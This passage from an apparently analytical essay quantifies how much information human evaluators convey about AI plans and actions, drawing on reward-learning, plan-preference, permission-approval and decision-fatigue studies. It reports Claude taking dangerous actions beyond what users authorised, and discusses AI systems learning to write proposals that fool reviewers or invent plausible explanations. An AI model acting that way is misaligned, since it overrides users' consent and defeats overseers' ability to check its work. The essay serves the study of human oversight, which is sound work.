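A much larger survey supports the same conclusion. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among four responses to everyday requests. The responses varied in whether they reflected traditional or secular values, and in whether they put security or self-expression first. Within every country, people's choices differed substantially on both dimensions.

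Some disagreement comes from how evaluators are instructed. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) used three annotators per example, and at first all three agreed on whether a response was correct 61% of the time. When they were asked to concentrate on major errors and omissions, this rose to 75%. If each annotator is independently right with probability p, all three agree with probability p³ + (1 − p)³ = 1 − 3p(1 − p), so accuracy would have risen from about 85% to 91%, and the information in each judgment from 0.38 to 0.56 bits. But the new instructions also narrowed the question, leaving out any preferences about minor faults.

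When a manager chooses a plan for her own clinic, how consistently she chooses matters more than whether her colleagues agree with her. Disagreements between people also matter when a reward model pools their judgments, because the model may end up with a compromise that none of them chose.

### Limited attention

So far accuracy has been a single number, but an evaluator may be very accurate on some comparisons and nearly blind on others. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this with one equation for the log odds of choosing one candidate over another:

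ℓ = η + β × Δ

The log odds ℓ are the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing a candidate divided by the probability of not choosing it. Δ is the gap in value between the two candidates, as the evaluator would judge it after considering everything relevant. β is her attention, which determines how strongly the gap affects her choice. η is a default, a pull towards one candidate for some other reason, such as its position on the page or a familiar format. With no default and the same attention for every pair, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

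Xing takes the idea from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the effort of gathering information. The harder the evidence is to take in, the lower β becomes. The equation is motivated by the theory but not fully derived from it. In practice, β would also reflect differences in evaluators' skill and any decline in their performance over a long session.

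A comparison can be difficult because the plans are close in value or because the evaluator's attention is low. If two plans differ in value by 0.2 and her attention is 1, the log odds of her picking the better plan are 0.2, so she picks it 55% of the time. Xing calls this "hard because close". If the plans differ by 2 but her attention is 0.1, the log odds and the percentage are the same. Xing calls this "hard because hidden".

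A Bradley–Terry model would treat both pairs as nearly equal in value. But choosing the worse plan in the close pair would hardly matter to the clinic manager, while the plans in the hidden pair might differ in a fee for missed appointments, listed on the fifth page of an appendix, that she would have strongly opposed if she had noticed it. Collecting more votes doesn't distinguish the two cases, because we can estimate only η + β × Δ from votes, and many combinations of the three quantities give the same total.

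When attention (β) is low and there is no default, a comparison carries about β² × Var(Δ)/8 nats of information, where Var(Δ) is the variance of the gap. Halving attention therefore cuts the information to about a quarter. For example, if the gap is equally likely to be +1 or −1, its variance is 1. Attention of 0.4 then gives 0.16/8 = 0.02 nats, or 0.029 bits, and attention of 0.2 gives 0.04/8 = 0.005 nats, or 0.007 bits.

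Xing also derives a lower limit on the number of independent labels needed to tell which of two candidates is better. For a gap of size δ in one direction or the other, and an error probability of at most α,

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)²/(βδ)²

If the error rate is 5% and attention multiplied by the gap is 0.2, the limit is 4 × 0.9²/0.2² = 81 labels. If attention halves, the limit rises to 324.

The real requirement is higher than 81 judgments. With no default, the best method is a majority vote, in which each vote is right 55% of the time. The standard deviation of the vote share is √(0.2475/n), and for a 5% error rate, the average lead over 50%, about 0.0498, must equal 1.645 standard deviations. That gives n = 0.2475 × (1.645/0.0498)² ≈ 270 votes. The clinic manager can't supply even 81 independent judgments of the same two plans, because she would remember her earlier answers and might overlook the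 same clause every time. Reading the plans once with more attention would help her far more than repeating the comparison.

### When correct majorities give the wrong ranking

Uneven attention can mislead a reward model even when most people get every comparison right. In Xing's example, candidates A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and people compare each pair equally often. The difference between B and C is easy to see, while A's advantages are hard to see. Taking 0.1 for the small number that Xing leaves as a variable gives:

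| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log odds | Better candidate wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| B against C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% |

The better candidate wins a majority every time, but the gaps between Bradley–Terry scores have to add up. If A leads B by 0.1 and B leads C by 0.5, A should lead C by 0.6. The votes show a lead of only 0.1, so the model's scores can't match all three gaps.

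For small log odds, the best fit is close to ordinary least squares. With C's score set at 0, the scores of A and B must satisfy 2A − B = 0.2 and 2B − A = 0.4, so A = 0.27 and B = 0.33. The model ranks B above A, although A is the best candidate and most voters preferred it to B. B scores high because it is obviously better than C. More votes in the same proportions would make the wrong ranking more certain. Ranking candidates by how many rivals they beat would give the right order here, because A beats both B and C.

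Xing looked for this kind of mismatch in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. From 57,477 comparisons of 64 models, Xing removed ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. About 4.2% of the pattern in the log odds, measured by squared size, was cyclic, meaning that no single set of scores could reproduce it. Random variation in the votes alone would produce a cyclic share of 2.5% on average, and would produce 4.2% or more only about 0.8% of the time.

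The effect was small. Using one score per model lost 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 bits after allowing for random variation. The effect also depended on how Xing treated ties. When ties counted as half a win for each side, the probability of the result arising by chance rose to 6%. The estimated excess was largest for coding questions, where careful checking probably takes the most effort, but it was not statistically clear there, and it was absent for mathematics.

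Limited attention is not the only possible cause. The votes come from many people and cover many questions, and people with consistent but different preferences can produce cycles in their combined votes. If one person ranks three models A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The website also chose which models to compare. Xing presents the result as evidence against a single score, and as consistent with limited attention but not proof of it.

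Even a complete absence of cycles would not rule out errors. If every evaluator overlooked the missed-appointment fee in every plan, their votes could fit a single ranking perfectly, but that ranking would ignore the fee.

A visual task that Xing reanalysed gives more direct evidence that attention varies. In it, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, and the experimenters knew the right answer each time. The most sensitive participant responded about six times as strongly to the same difference as the least sensitive one. By the square rule, each of that participant's answers would give up to 36 times as much information on difficult comparisons.

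Each answer in the task carried 0.33 bits about the direction and size of the difference together, but only 0.0001 bits about its size alone. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size, because people averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging angles is much simpler than judging plans, and people could take longer over a plan because the decision is close or because the text is long.

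How people read may help to distinguish evaluators' errors from their disagreements. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded people's reading while they compared AI responses. Annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to re-read, while those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the responses at least twice. These are only correlations, but they fit the idea that re-reading uncovers hidden differences and that switching back and forth signals indecision.

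## Whether choices track how plans turn out

Rater agreement and repeat judgments measure reliability, or how consistently people choose. They don't measure validity, which here means whether the chosen plans work out better than the rejected ones. Raters who share a bias can agree on every comparison and still choose plans that work out worse.

A person's choice of plan can depend on both their values and their predictions. In the invented clinic example, the manager might object to charging for missed appointments whatever the fee achieved, and no result could prove that preference wrong. But if she picks a plan with a fee because she expects it to reduce missed appointments, she is making a prediction that could be checked against the clinic's records.

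Suppose a manager compares two plans for the invented clinic. She picks the plan she would prefer with full understanding 90% of the time, but the plan she would prefer works better in practice only 60% of the time. If her mistakes are independent of which plan works better, she picks the better-working plan with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%. By the formula for accuracy, her choice carries 0.53 bits about her preference but only 0.02 bits about which plan will work better. Reading more carefully would hardly help, because perfect accuracy would raise the 58% only to 60%, or 0.03 bits. A second manager with the same tastes and accuracy would agree with her 82% of the time, so checking their agreement would not reveal how poorly their choices predict which plan will work better.

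### Preferred plans and helpful plans

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people prefer the plans that help them most. They built an interface, Planorama, in which 126 people answered 300 multi-step maths and trivia questions with the help of AI-written plans. Each question had two plans, both from one of four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Qwen2 72B and Llama 3 405B). The researchers asked the models to vary the plans' strategy, level of detail and number of steps without giving away any answers, then checked the 600 plans by hand.

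Participants saw both plans for a question and picked the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or declared a tie. They then received one of the two plans at random, regardless of their choice. They followed it one step at a time, with a calculator for maths or a web search for trivia, and had three minutes to find the answer. This produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 plan executions, or about 19 comparisons per pair of plans and 7 executions per plan.

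Nobody could try both plans for a question, because the first attempt would reveal the answer. A plan might therefore look helpful only because more skilled people happened to receive it. To correct for this, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items together. Here an item is a question combined with one of its plans, and the chance of a correct first answer is

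P = 1/(1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

where θ is the person's skill, β is the item's difficulty, and γ is how sharply success depends on the gap between them. With γ = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, with a person's skill and an item's difficulty in place of two candidates' scores. A second equation uses the same skill and difficulty scores to predict how long a correct answer takes. Both plans in a pair serve the same question, so the one with the lower difficulty score is the more helpful.

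The plan that most participants preferred was the more helpful one in 52.0% of the maths pairs and 55.7% of the trivia pairs, with ties counted as half. These figures correspond to about 0.001 and 0.009 bits of information per pair. The researchers also tested six reward models and GPT-4o, which they used both as a judge that predicted which plan would help people and as an agent that followed the plans itself.

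| Signal | Maths | Trivia | Bits (maths) | Bits (trivia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' majority vote | 52.0% | 55.7% | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| GPT-4o's judgment | 58.7% | 56.3% | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| GPT-4o's own success with the plans | 57.3% | 62.7% | 0.016 | 0.047 |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% | up to 0.029 | up to 0.003 |

The percentages show how often each signal matched the plan that helped people more. Most differences between rows are too small to support firm conclusions with this number of questions.

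### How uncertain the result is

The percentages imply 150 pairs in each subject, since 52.0% of 150 is 78 and 55.7% is about 83.5. The preferred plan therefore scored 161.5 out of 300. Balepur and colleagues counted 129 pairs in which most people preferred the less helpful plan. The other 9.5 lost points (300 − 161.5 − 129) must come from ties, at half a point each. That makes 19 ties and leaves 152 pairs in which most people preferred the more helpful plan.

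With 150 pairs, the standard error for maths is √(0.52 × 0.48/150) ≈ 4.1 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from about 44% to 60%. For trivia it runs from about 48% to 64%. The top of each range would give 0.03 bits per pair for maths and 0.05 for trivia. Both ranges include 50%, so the votes may have carried no information about which plan was more helpful.

The labels of which plan is more helpful are also uncertain, which could hide some of the voters' skill. With seven executions per plan and a success rate of 85%, the gap in observed accuracy between two equally good plans would have a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15/7) ≈ 19 percentage points. The item response model reduces this problem by using response times and people's results on other questions, but can't remove it. If the labels were right 75% of the time, the true match rate *a* for trivia would satisfy 0.75a +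 0.25(1 − a) = 0.557, which gives 61%, or 0.04 bits. The top of the sampling range would become 77%, or 0.23 bits. The 75% is an assumption, but the calculation shows that the estimate of 0.009 bits is less precise than it looks.

Balepur and colleagues also made a comparison that doesn't depend on these labels. The interface assigned plans at random, so they could compare people who received the plan they had picked with people who received the one they had rejected. Accuracy and speed rarely differed between the two groups. This also counts against the idea that people choose well for themselves and only the majority vote goes wrong. But if the two plans in most pairs were about equally useful, even someone who always picked the better one would have gained very little.

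### What made plans attractive

Balepur and colleagues then looked for features that predicted the votes. People preferred plans with fewer and shorter steps. Each extra step was associated with a drop in a plan's lead over its rival of about 12 percentage points in maths and 8 in trivia. Trivia voters also liked plans that repeated words from the question, and maths voters liked plans that reused the same words throughout, perhaps because such plans looked more structured.

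These features explained 12% of the variation in people's preferences in maths and 14% in trivia. They explained none of the variation in helpfulness in maths and 5% in trivia. The preference for brevity was justified in trivia, where shorter plans did help people more.

The researchers also read the 129 pairs in which the majority was wrong. In one pair, both plans had people look up a film director's notable work, but one had them look for his "major films" and the other for his "biggest box office hit". Voters preferred the second, perhaps because it sounded more engaging. Five people who followed it searched for the biggest hit and landed on a page about *John Carter*, a flop. Only 67% of the people who used this plan answered correctly, while everyone who used the other plan did.

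Similarly, on a maths question about basketball, most voters preferred a plan that used season totals over one that started with the average per game. Both methods were valid, but accuracy was 30% with the preferred plan and 100% with the other. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the preferred method was more familiar.

These faults would have been hard to spot in advance. When the researchers examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans, they found that most people had made a mistake while carrying out a correct step. An evaluator who checked every step for errors would have approved many of those plans. To predict the failures, she would have needed to know where other people would make mistakes or what a search engine would return.

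Reward models had some of the same weaknesses. In trivia, all six matched people's preferences more often (60% to 66%) than what helped people (51% to 53%). In maths, only two of the six showed this pattern. All six did worse than chance at predicting which plans would help the GPT-4o agent, scoring 35% to 43%.

### How far the result extends

Planorama's questions had a single right answer that people could find within three minutes, and success meant finding it quickly. A clinic's appointment system has to satisfy patients, doctors and receptionists for years, and no single score can show whether it works. The manager might be a better judge than the participants were, because she knows her clinic, while they had little reason to know much about the Auckland Aces, a cricket team in one trivia question. But she may wait months to find out whether a choice was good, and she would never see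 how the rejected plans would have done.

The researchers had already checked all the plans, so participants were choosing between two reasonable options, and the study doesn't show that people fail to reject bad plans. Participants also saw some comparisons with one clearly wrong plan as an attention check, and the researchers removed only seven people for failing checks of any kind. Evaluators may be good at rejecting plans with obvious faults and much worse at choosing among the rest.

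Helpfulness isn't the only thing that matters in a plan, since someone might reasonably prefer one that is slower but more pleasant to follow. Balepur and colleagues warn that training models only on what helps people could be paternalistic, and compare it to telling people to eat their vegetables.

### Plausible plans and misplaced trust

Often a person sees only one plan and has to decide whether to trust it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight and making a credit card payment. An AI agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out with software tools in a simulated environment. The study examined how taking part in planning, execution or both affected people's trust and the final results.

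Taking part helped people repair imperfect plans and correct errors during execution. But it didn't help them trust the agent when its results were right and doubt it when they were wrong. One possible reason, which He et al. suggest but their experiment didn't establish, is that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent even when it was wrong.

Involvement also had drawbacks. It took a lot of mental effort, made people less confident in their decisions, and made the plans worse in some tasks. People can convey far more by editing a plan than by approving it, but their edits may include mistakes. For example, the manager in the invented clinic could rewrite the rule for same-day appointments exactly as she wants it and accidentally leave no slots free on Monday mornings.

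### The counting argument

In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Jan Leike (2022) proposed that researchers could work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, by building a system aligned well enough to help them find better methods. They would not need to solve the problem once and for all. Human reviewers would have to judge the system's proposals, and several commenters argued that it might learn to write proposals that look good but don't work.

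One commenter worried that very few of the plans that look promising to a reviewer would work. The commenter guessed that, of the 2^10,000 possible strings of 10,000 bits (about 1,250 characters of ordinary text), about 2^1,000 are coherent English, 2^200 are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2^100 are proposals that would work. If a system produced a promising-looking proposal at random, the chance that it would work would be 2^100/2^200 = 2^−100, or about 1 in 10^30.

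Selecting promising proposals from random strings takes 10,000 − 200 = 9,800 bits, and the reviewer's approval can supply all of them. Selecting correct proposals from the promising ones takes another 100 bits. More selection on appearance can't supply these, because correct and incorrect proposals look equally good to the reviewer. The commenter thought the 100 bits could plausibly come from elsewhere, such as from a system that worked the way the most truthful human researchers do and so would mostly write correct proposals in the first place.

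A smaller version applies to the invented clinic. About 2^38 plans follow the manager's instructions. Suppose 2^20 of them would look good to her, and 2^15 of those would work well. A good-looking plan drawn at random then has a 1 in 32 chance of working, so she needs 5 more bits of selection. If she sees eight good-looking plans, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − (31/32)^8 ≈ 22%. But if she picks the most attractive of the eight, and attractiveness is unrelated to how well a plan works, that plan still has a 1 in 32 chance of working, or about 3%, and the chance would be the same if she picked from a thousand.

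Balepur and colleagues' results partly fit this picture. Their participants chose between plans that had already passed a quality check, and their votes only weakly indicated which plan would help more. But the majority was right slightly more often than it was wrong, so the study gives no evidence that attractive plans were systematically worse. Nothing specifically rewarded the models for fooling these voters, whereas training a system to win reviewers' approval would reward it for fooling them.

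### Replies to the argument

In the discussion of Leike's post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth similarly argued that ten-page documents that look good and are good must be exponentially rarer than ones that merely look good. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that by the same reasoning, almost everything a human researcher wrote to look like good alignment work would be persuasive but wrong. He thought this was "kind of true and kind of not true", and suggested replacing the count of documents with a thought experiment in which the work is delegated to a sociopathic human.

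Christiano's objection shows that the argument wrongly treats a count of possible documents as a probability. There are far more wrong answers than right ones to 317 × 482, but a calculator doesn't pick its answer at random. The 1 in 10^30 figure applies only if the generator is equally likely to write any promising proposal. A real generator's output depends on its training, which the count doesn't reflect.

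Wentworth answered that people can examine the thinking behind their own proposals, so they can trust the process as well as the result. They can give others some of the same assurance by explaining their reasoning well, because people find it harder to fake a whole train of thought than a conclusion. He expected this to work much less well for AI systems, whose thinking may be so unlike ours that they find it easier to invent a readable explanation than to actually reason that way. Another commenter pointed out that people's proposals may contain honest mistakes, but people are unlikely to have selected them for looking safe when they aren't.

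How long reviewers have also matters. When someone asked whether the 2^200 promising proposals would survive a week of study by an expert such as Christiano, the reply was a set of guesses about how the number would shrink:

| Scrutiny | Proposals that still look promising | Selection still needed |
|---|---|---|
| A quick check during training | 2^300 | 200 bits |
| Christiano, one day | 2^250 | 150 bits |
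| Christiano, one month | 2^200 | 100 bits |
| Christiano, five years | 2^150 | 50 bits |

The last column subtracts the 100 bits' worth of correct proposals. Even after five years, only about 1 in 1.1 quadrillion of the proposals that still looked promising would be correct. These numbers are guesses. Christiano also expected scrutiny to change the incentives. He agreed that fooling reviewers is easier than doing good work when they look only briefly, but he thought good work would quickly become easier with long evaluations and well-informed critics.

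Leike doubted that unaided reviewers could reject every bad proposal. He noted that rejecting good ones matters less, since a system can generate more. He was more optimistic about reviewers who have AI assistance in finding flaws, who would only need to be better at evaluating proposals than people with the same assistance are at writing them. Another commenter thought that the problem arises mainly when developers train a system to maximise reviewers' approval, and that a system imitating existing human research would be no more likely to fool reviewers than that research is.

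Wentworth and Christiano traced their disagreement to whether better evaluation makes much difference before it is nearly perfect. Christiano thought it obviously did. Wentworth argued that evaluation is easy only in fields such as mathematics and physics where people have already defined precisely what they are looking for, and that alignment doesn't have such definitions yet. Christiano replied that the definitions are themselves much easier to recognise than to invent.

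Both positions still appear in later writing. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) summarises the worry that grading research may be only slightly easier than producing it. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is most optimistic about research that people can check with experiments or formal methods, and thinks such research could help with the more conceptual work that they can't check that way. A clinic plan has parts of both kinds. After a month, the manager could count the patients who missed appointments, but she couldn't determine by counting whether the fee was fair.

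## Fatigue, reading time and the rate per hour

An evaluator's accuracy may fall over a working day. People who supervise AI systems often answer many requests in a row and may pay less attention to the fiftieth than to the first. Reading also takes time, and an evaluator's time is limited, so the number of bits she can convey in an hour or a day matters more than the number in each choice.

### Approving commands all day

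Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests. At those rates, a reply to a plan conveys on average at most 0.96 bits about the user's preferences, and a reply to a permission request at most 0.19 bits. A user who rejected 3% of requests at random would also produce 0.19 bits of entropy per reply, but her replies would convey nothing about her preferences.

The 0.96-bit figure for plans has the same weakness. A user might reject a plan because it gets something wrong, because she has changed her mind about the task, or because she is curious what else the model would propose.

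Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. In the August 2026 data they accepted 97%, so the entropy of a reply fell from 0.37 to 0.19 bits. This may not mean users had become more careless, since the models and the mix of requests could also have changed. But many users had arranged to see fewer requests. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

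### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study to see how well people review these permission requests. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The share who did so was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

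How much information a reply gives about danger also depends on how often people block safe commands. I assume that they block 3% of them, the same as the overall rejection rate, and that half of all commands are dangerous. Early in a session, a tester would then block (17% + 3%)/2 = 10% of commands, so her reply would have an entropy of 0.469 bits. If we already knew whether each command was dangerous, the entropy would average (0.658 + 0.194)/2 = 0.426 bits. Her reply therefore gives about 0.04 bits of information about whether a command is dangerous.

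| Point in session | Dangerous commands blocked | Safe commands blocked (assumed) | Entropy of reply | Entropy once danger is known | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 17% | 3% | 0.469 | 0.426 | 0.043 |
| After 50 or more requests | 5% | 3% | 0.242 | 0.240 | 0.002 |

After 50 requests, the testers blocked dangerous commands only slightly more often than they were assumed to block safe ones, so their answers barely depended on what the command did. It would take more than 20 of these later replies to convey as much information as one early reply.

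The size of the drop depends on the assumptions. If tired testers also blocked fewer safe commands, say 1%, the later figure would be 0.011 bits instead of 0.002. The calculation also assumes even odds that a command is dangerous, but dangerous commands are rare in ordinary work. If only one command in 100 were dangerous, even an early reply would convey 0.002 bits, partly because there would be less uncertainty to resolve.

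The study has other weaknesses. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may just have clicked faster. The testers also weren't protecting their own code. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, too. It published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default on several of its plans. In this mode, an automated classifier checks actions in the user's place.

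The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it would have allowed. Using both checks would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, hardly more than the classifier alone. The programmer Simon Willison agreed on his blog the next day that constant requests for approval don't lead to safe behaviour. But he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims, especially about attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads.

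A classifier can also detect danger and still be wrong about what the user wants. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had taken a dangerous action beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. An attentive user could have corrected that mistake, because she knew what she had agreed to.

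### A game with more threats

People did much better in a browser game in which they approved or denied an AI coding agent's commands against the clock. According to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players made 409,000 decisions in over 40,000 runs and caught about 66% of the threats. Assuming they also blocked a fifth of the safe commands and half the commands were threats, each reply would carry about 0.16 bits, nearly four times the early figure for Anthropic's testers.

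The game made threats much easier to expect, because it warned players about them and about 34% of the commands were threats. Some players also caught threats by blocking nearly everything. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. In 45% of cases, players blocked a routine command that clears out old build files.

Players missed more threats when the danger was less visible. They approved 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one to delete every file on the computer, but 35% of those that reached beyond the task, such as one to read stored passwords. The most-missed threat, which 64.7% of players approved, looked like a routine request to run a project script. The log just above the request showed the script's contents, which sent data to an outside server. This is a good example of Xing's "hard because hidden",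 since the two answers differ greatly in value but the evidence is easy to overlook.

Players also missed more threats towards the end of a run, after improving over the first few commands. scalex.dev suggests the clock may be responsible, because players running out of time might have rushed to fit in a few more commands. The post stresses that this was a game, not an academic study. The results support the idea that people miss threats when they hurry, but they can't show whether the late misses came from hurry or fatigue.

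### Vigilance and decision fatigue

The testers' decline resembles a loss of vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare signals during a long, mostly uneventful watch. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people who watched a clock-like hand for occasional double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour. Decision fatigue is a different idea: that making decisions is itself tiring, and that people then make later decisions less carefully or fall back on an easy default.

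The best-known evidence for decision fatigue is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a study of 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. The paper suggests that tired judges chose the easier option of refusing, which left things as they were. If so, the last rulings before a break carried almost no information about the prisoners, since a judge who refuses everyone conveys 0 bits.

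Critics have offered explanations other than tiredness. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed participants in the hearings and concluded that prisoners without lawyers, who were less likely to get parole, usually came last in a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for whether prisoners had lawyers. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, pointed out that favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will therefore tend to finish each session with refusals.

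Glöckner simulated a judge who worked this way and never made a mistake. With five minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases would still fit into the session, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. The simulated rulings declined about as steeply as the real ones. Glöckner also noted that the original effect was surprisingly large. When 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants tested whether mental effort weakens later self-control, they found an effect close to zero.

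Newer data suggest a real but smaller decline. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) collected 804 more rulings from the same setting and found that the share of prisoners granted parole fell from 60% to around 30%. They tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that judges' planning was the main cause. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the original study, and the additional rulings date from 2005 to 2008, so an independent test elsewhere would be more convincing.

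Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) found no evidence of decision fatigue in one such test, reported in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They studied nurses who answer a Swedish medical advice line and rate how urgently each caller needs care. The journal accepted their plan before they had access to the data, which covered 231,076 phone calls and 174 nurses. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of a morning shift took calls from the same queue as nurses who had just started. The first group had worked 6.5 hours on average and the second 0.6 hours.

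If decision fatigue mattered, the tired nurses should have given their usual rating more often, or rated calls as more urgent to be safe. Neither effect appeared, and comparing calls before and after breaks didn't reveal one either. In all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had one. The researchers had found the same result in an earlier set of 203,100 judgments, which they used to plan the study.

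In the same records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m. and to 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think that this change probably reflects who calls at night and which clinics are open. Someone who used time of day to measure tiredness might attribute it to fatigue instead.

Other field studies do report fatigue. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026) includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which financial analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (2021) reports that bank credit officers, whose cases were ordered by software, made costly decisions when tired. The effect may therefore depend on the kind of work, and given the nurses' results, we shouldn't assume that every evaluator gets worse with fatigue.

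The nurses' job also differed from approving commands. Nurses had to talk to each caller before choosing one of five ratings, and they gave the highest to about 16% of rated calls. The testers could answer with one click, and nearly every command was safe. Choosing among eight plans seems closer to the nurses' work because every set requires a real decision. A manager's accuracy might therefore hold up longer than the testers' did, but Andersson and colleagues measured whether the nurses' ratings shifted, not whether they were correct.

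### Bits per hour

In the invented clinic example, the eight plans are 600 words each, or 4,800 words in total. If we assume the manager reads 240 words a minute, she needs 20 minutes to read them all. She could then make 3 choices an hour, or 24 in an 8-hour day, if she took no breaks and chose as soon as she finished reading. At the maximum of 3 bits per choice, that gives 3 × 24 = 72 bits a day. If she finds the best plan half the time, the correction for error lowers this to about 0.6 bits per choice, or about 14 bits a day.

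These totals are proportional to reading speed. At 160 words a minute, each set would take half an hour, and she would convey at most 48 bits a day, or about 10 after accounting for error. Real evaluations can be much slower. The GDPval experts spent more than an hour on the average comparison, and each comparison conveyed about 0.33 bits, so eight hours at that pace would yield less than 3 bits.

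Fatigue would lower the total further. Suppose the invented manager finds the best plan half the time in the morning but 35% of the time in the afternoon. An afternoon choice would then carry 3 − 0.93 − 0.65 × 2.81 ≈ 0.24 bits, and the day's total would fall to 12 × 0.6 + 12 × 0.24 ≈ 10 bits. The drop to 35% is only an illustration, and the field studies give conflicting evidence on whether to expect any drop.

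She could also read faster. If she took 10 minutes over each set, she would make 48 choices a day, and she would convey more in total as long as she found the best plan more than about 38% of the time. But each choice would be less reliable, so reading faster would be worse if the clinic needed only one plan.

The kind of answer she gives matters as well. At 240 words a minute, the upper limits are:

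| Task | Reading time | Most bits per answer | Most bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one of eight plans | 20 minutes | 3 | 9 |
| Compare two plans | 5 minutes | 1 | 12 |
| Approve or reject one plan | 2.5 minutes | 1 | 24 |
| Rank eight plans | 20 minutes | 15.3 | 46 |

These figures count only reading time, and ranking eight plans would take noticeably longer than picking one. The rate for approvals also assumes she is equally likely to say yes or no. Even so, picking a single favourite conveys the least information per hour of reading, because she forms some opinion of all eight plans but reports only which one she liked best.

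### Ten bits per second

All of these rates are far below the rate at which people can express themselves. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour in general conveys about 10 bits per second. At that rate, an 8-hour day would convey 10 × 28,800 = 288,000 bits, 4,000 times the manager's maximum of 72 and about 20,000 times her 14.

The estimate measures how many different actions a person could take in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. For example, a skilled typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at 5 characters a word. Because English text is predictable, each character carries only about 1 bit, so she conveys about 10 bits per second. Pressing a key harder doesn't count, because the text stays the same. In an interview with The Transmitter, Meister described the rate as "how many binary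 decisions you can make in a second".

Zheng and Meister found similar rates in very different activities. One champion at blindfolded Rubik's cube solving studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before starting. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65/5.5 ≈ 11.8 bits per second. Experiments in which people press the right button for each signal give about 5 bits per second, and estimates for reading English range from 28 to 45.

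The figure doesn't cover everything the brain does. In *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (Case Western Reserve University, 2025), Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but thought that including unconscious processes, such as those involved in walking, could give much higher rates. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, adds that all the measurements come from people doing fixed tasks with ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought inside the brain.

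An evaluator, though, is limited mainly by the time she needs to work out what to choose. At 10 bits per second she could express a 3-bit choice in 0.3 seconds, but she spends 20 minutes deciding. In that time she reads about 24,000 characters, or 24,000 bits at the typist's one bit per character, and then gives one of eight possible answers.

The typist's rate also counts bits of text, not bits of preference. Suppose the invented manager types "No fee for missed appointments". At 10 characters a second, this takes 3 seconds and comes to about 30 bits of text. It rules out one of four equally likely options for that decision, so it conveys 2 − log₂ 3 ≈ 0.4 bits of her preference. That is two thirds of what she conveys, after error, by reading eight plans and picking one. She can type it so quickly only because she already knows that missed appointments are an issue and has decided what she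 thinks about them. Jiang makes the related point that a few words can convey a great deal in conversation because the listener already shares the background.

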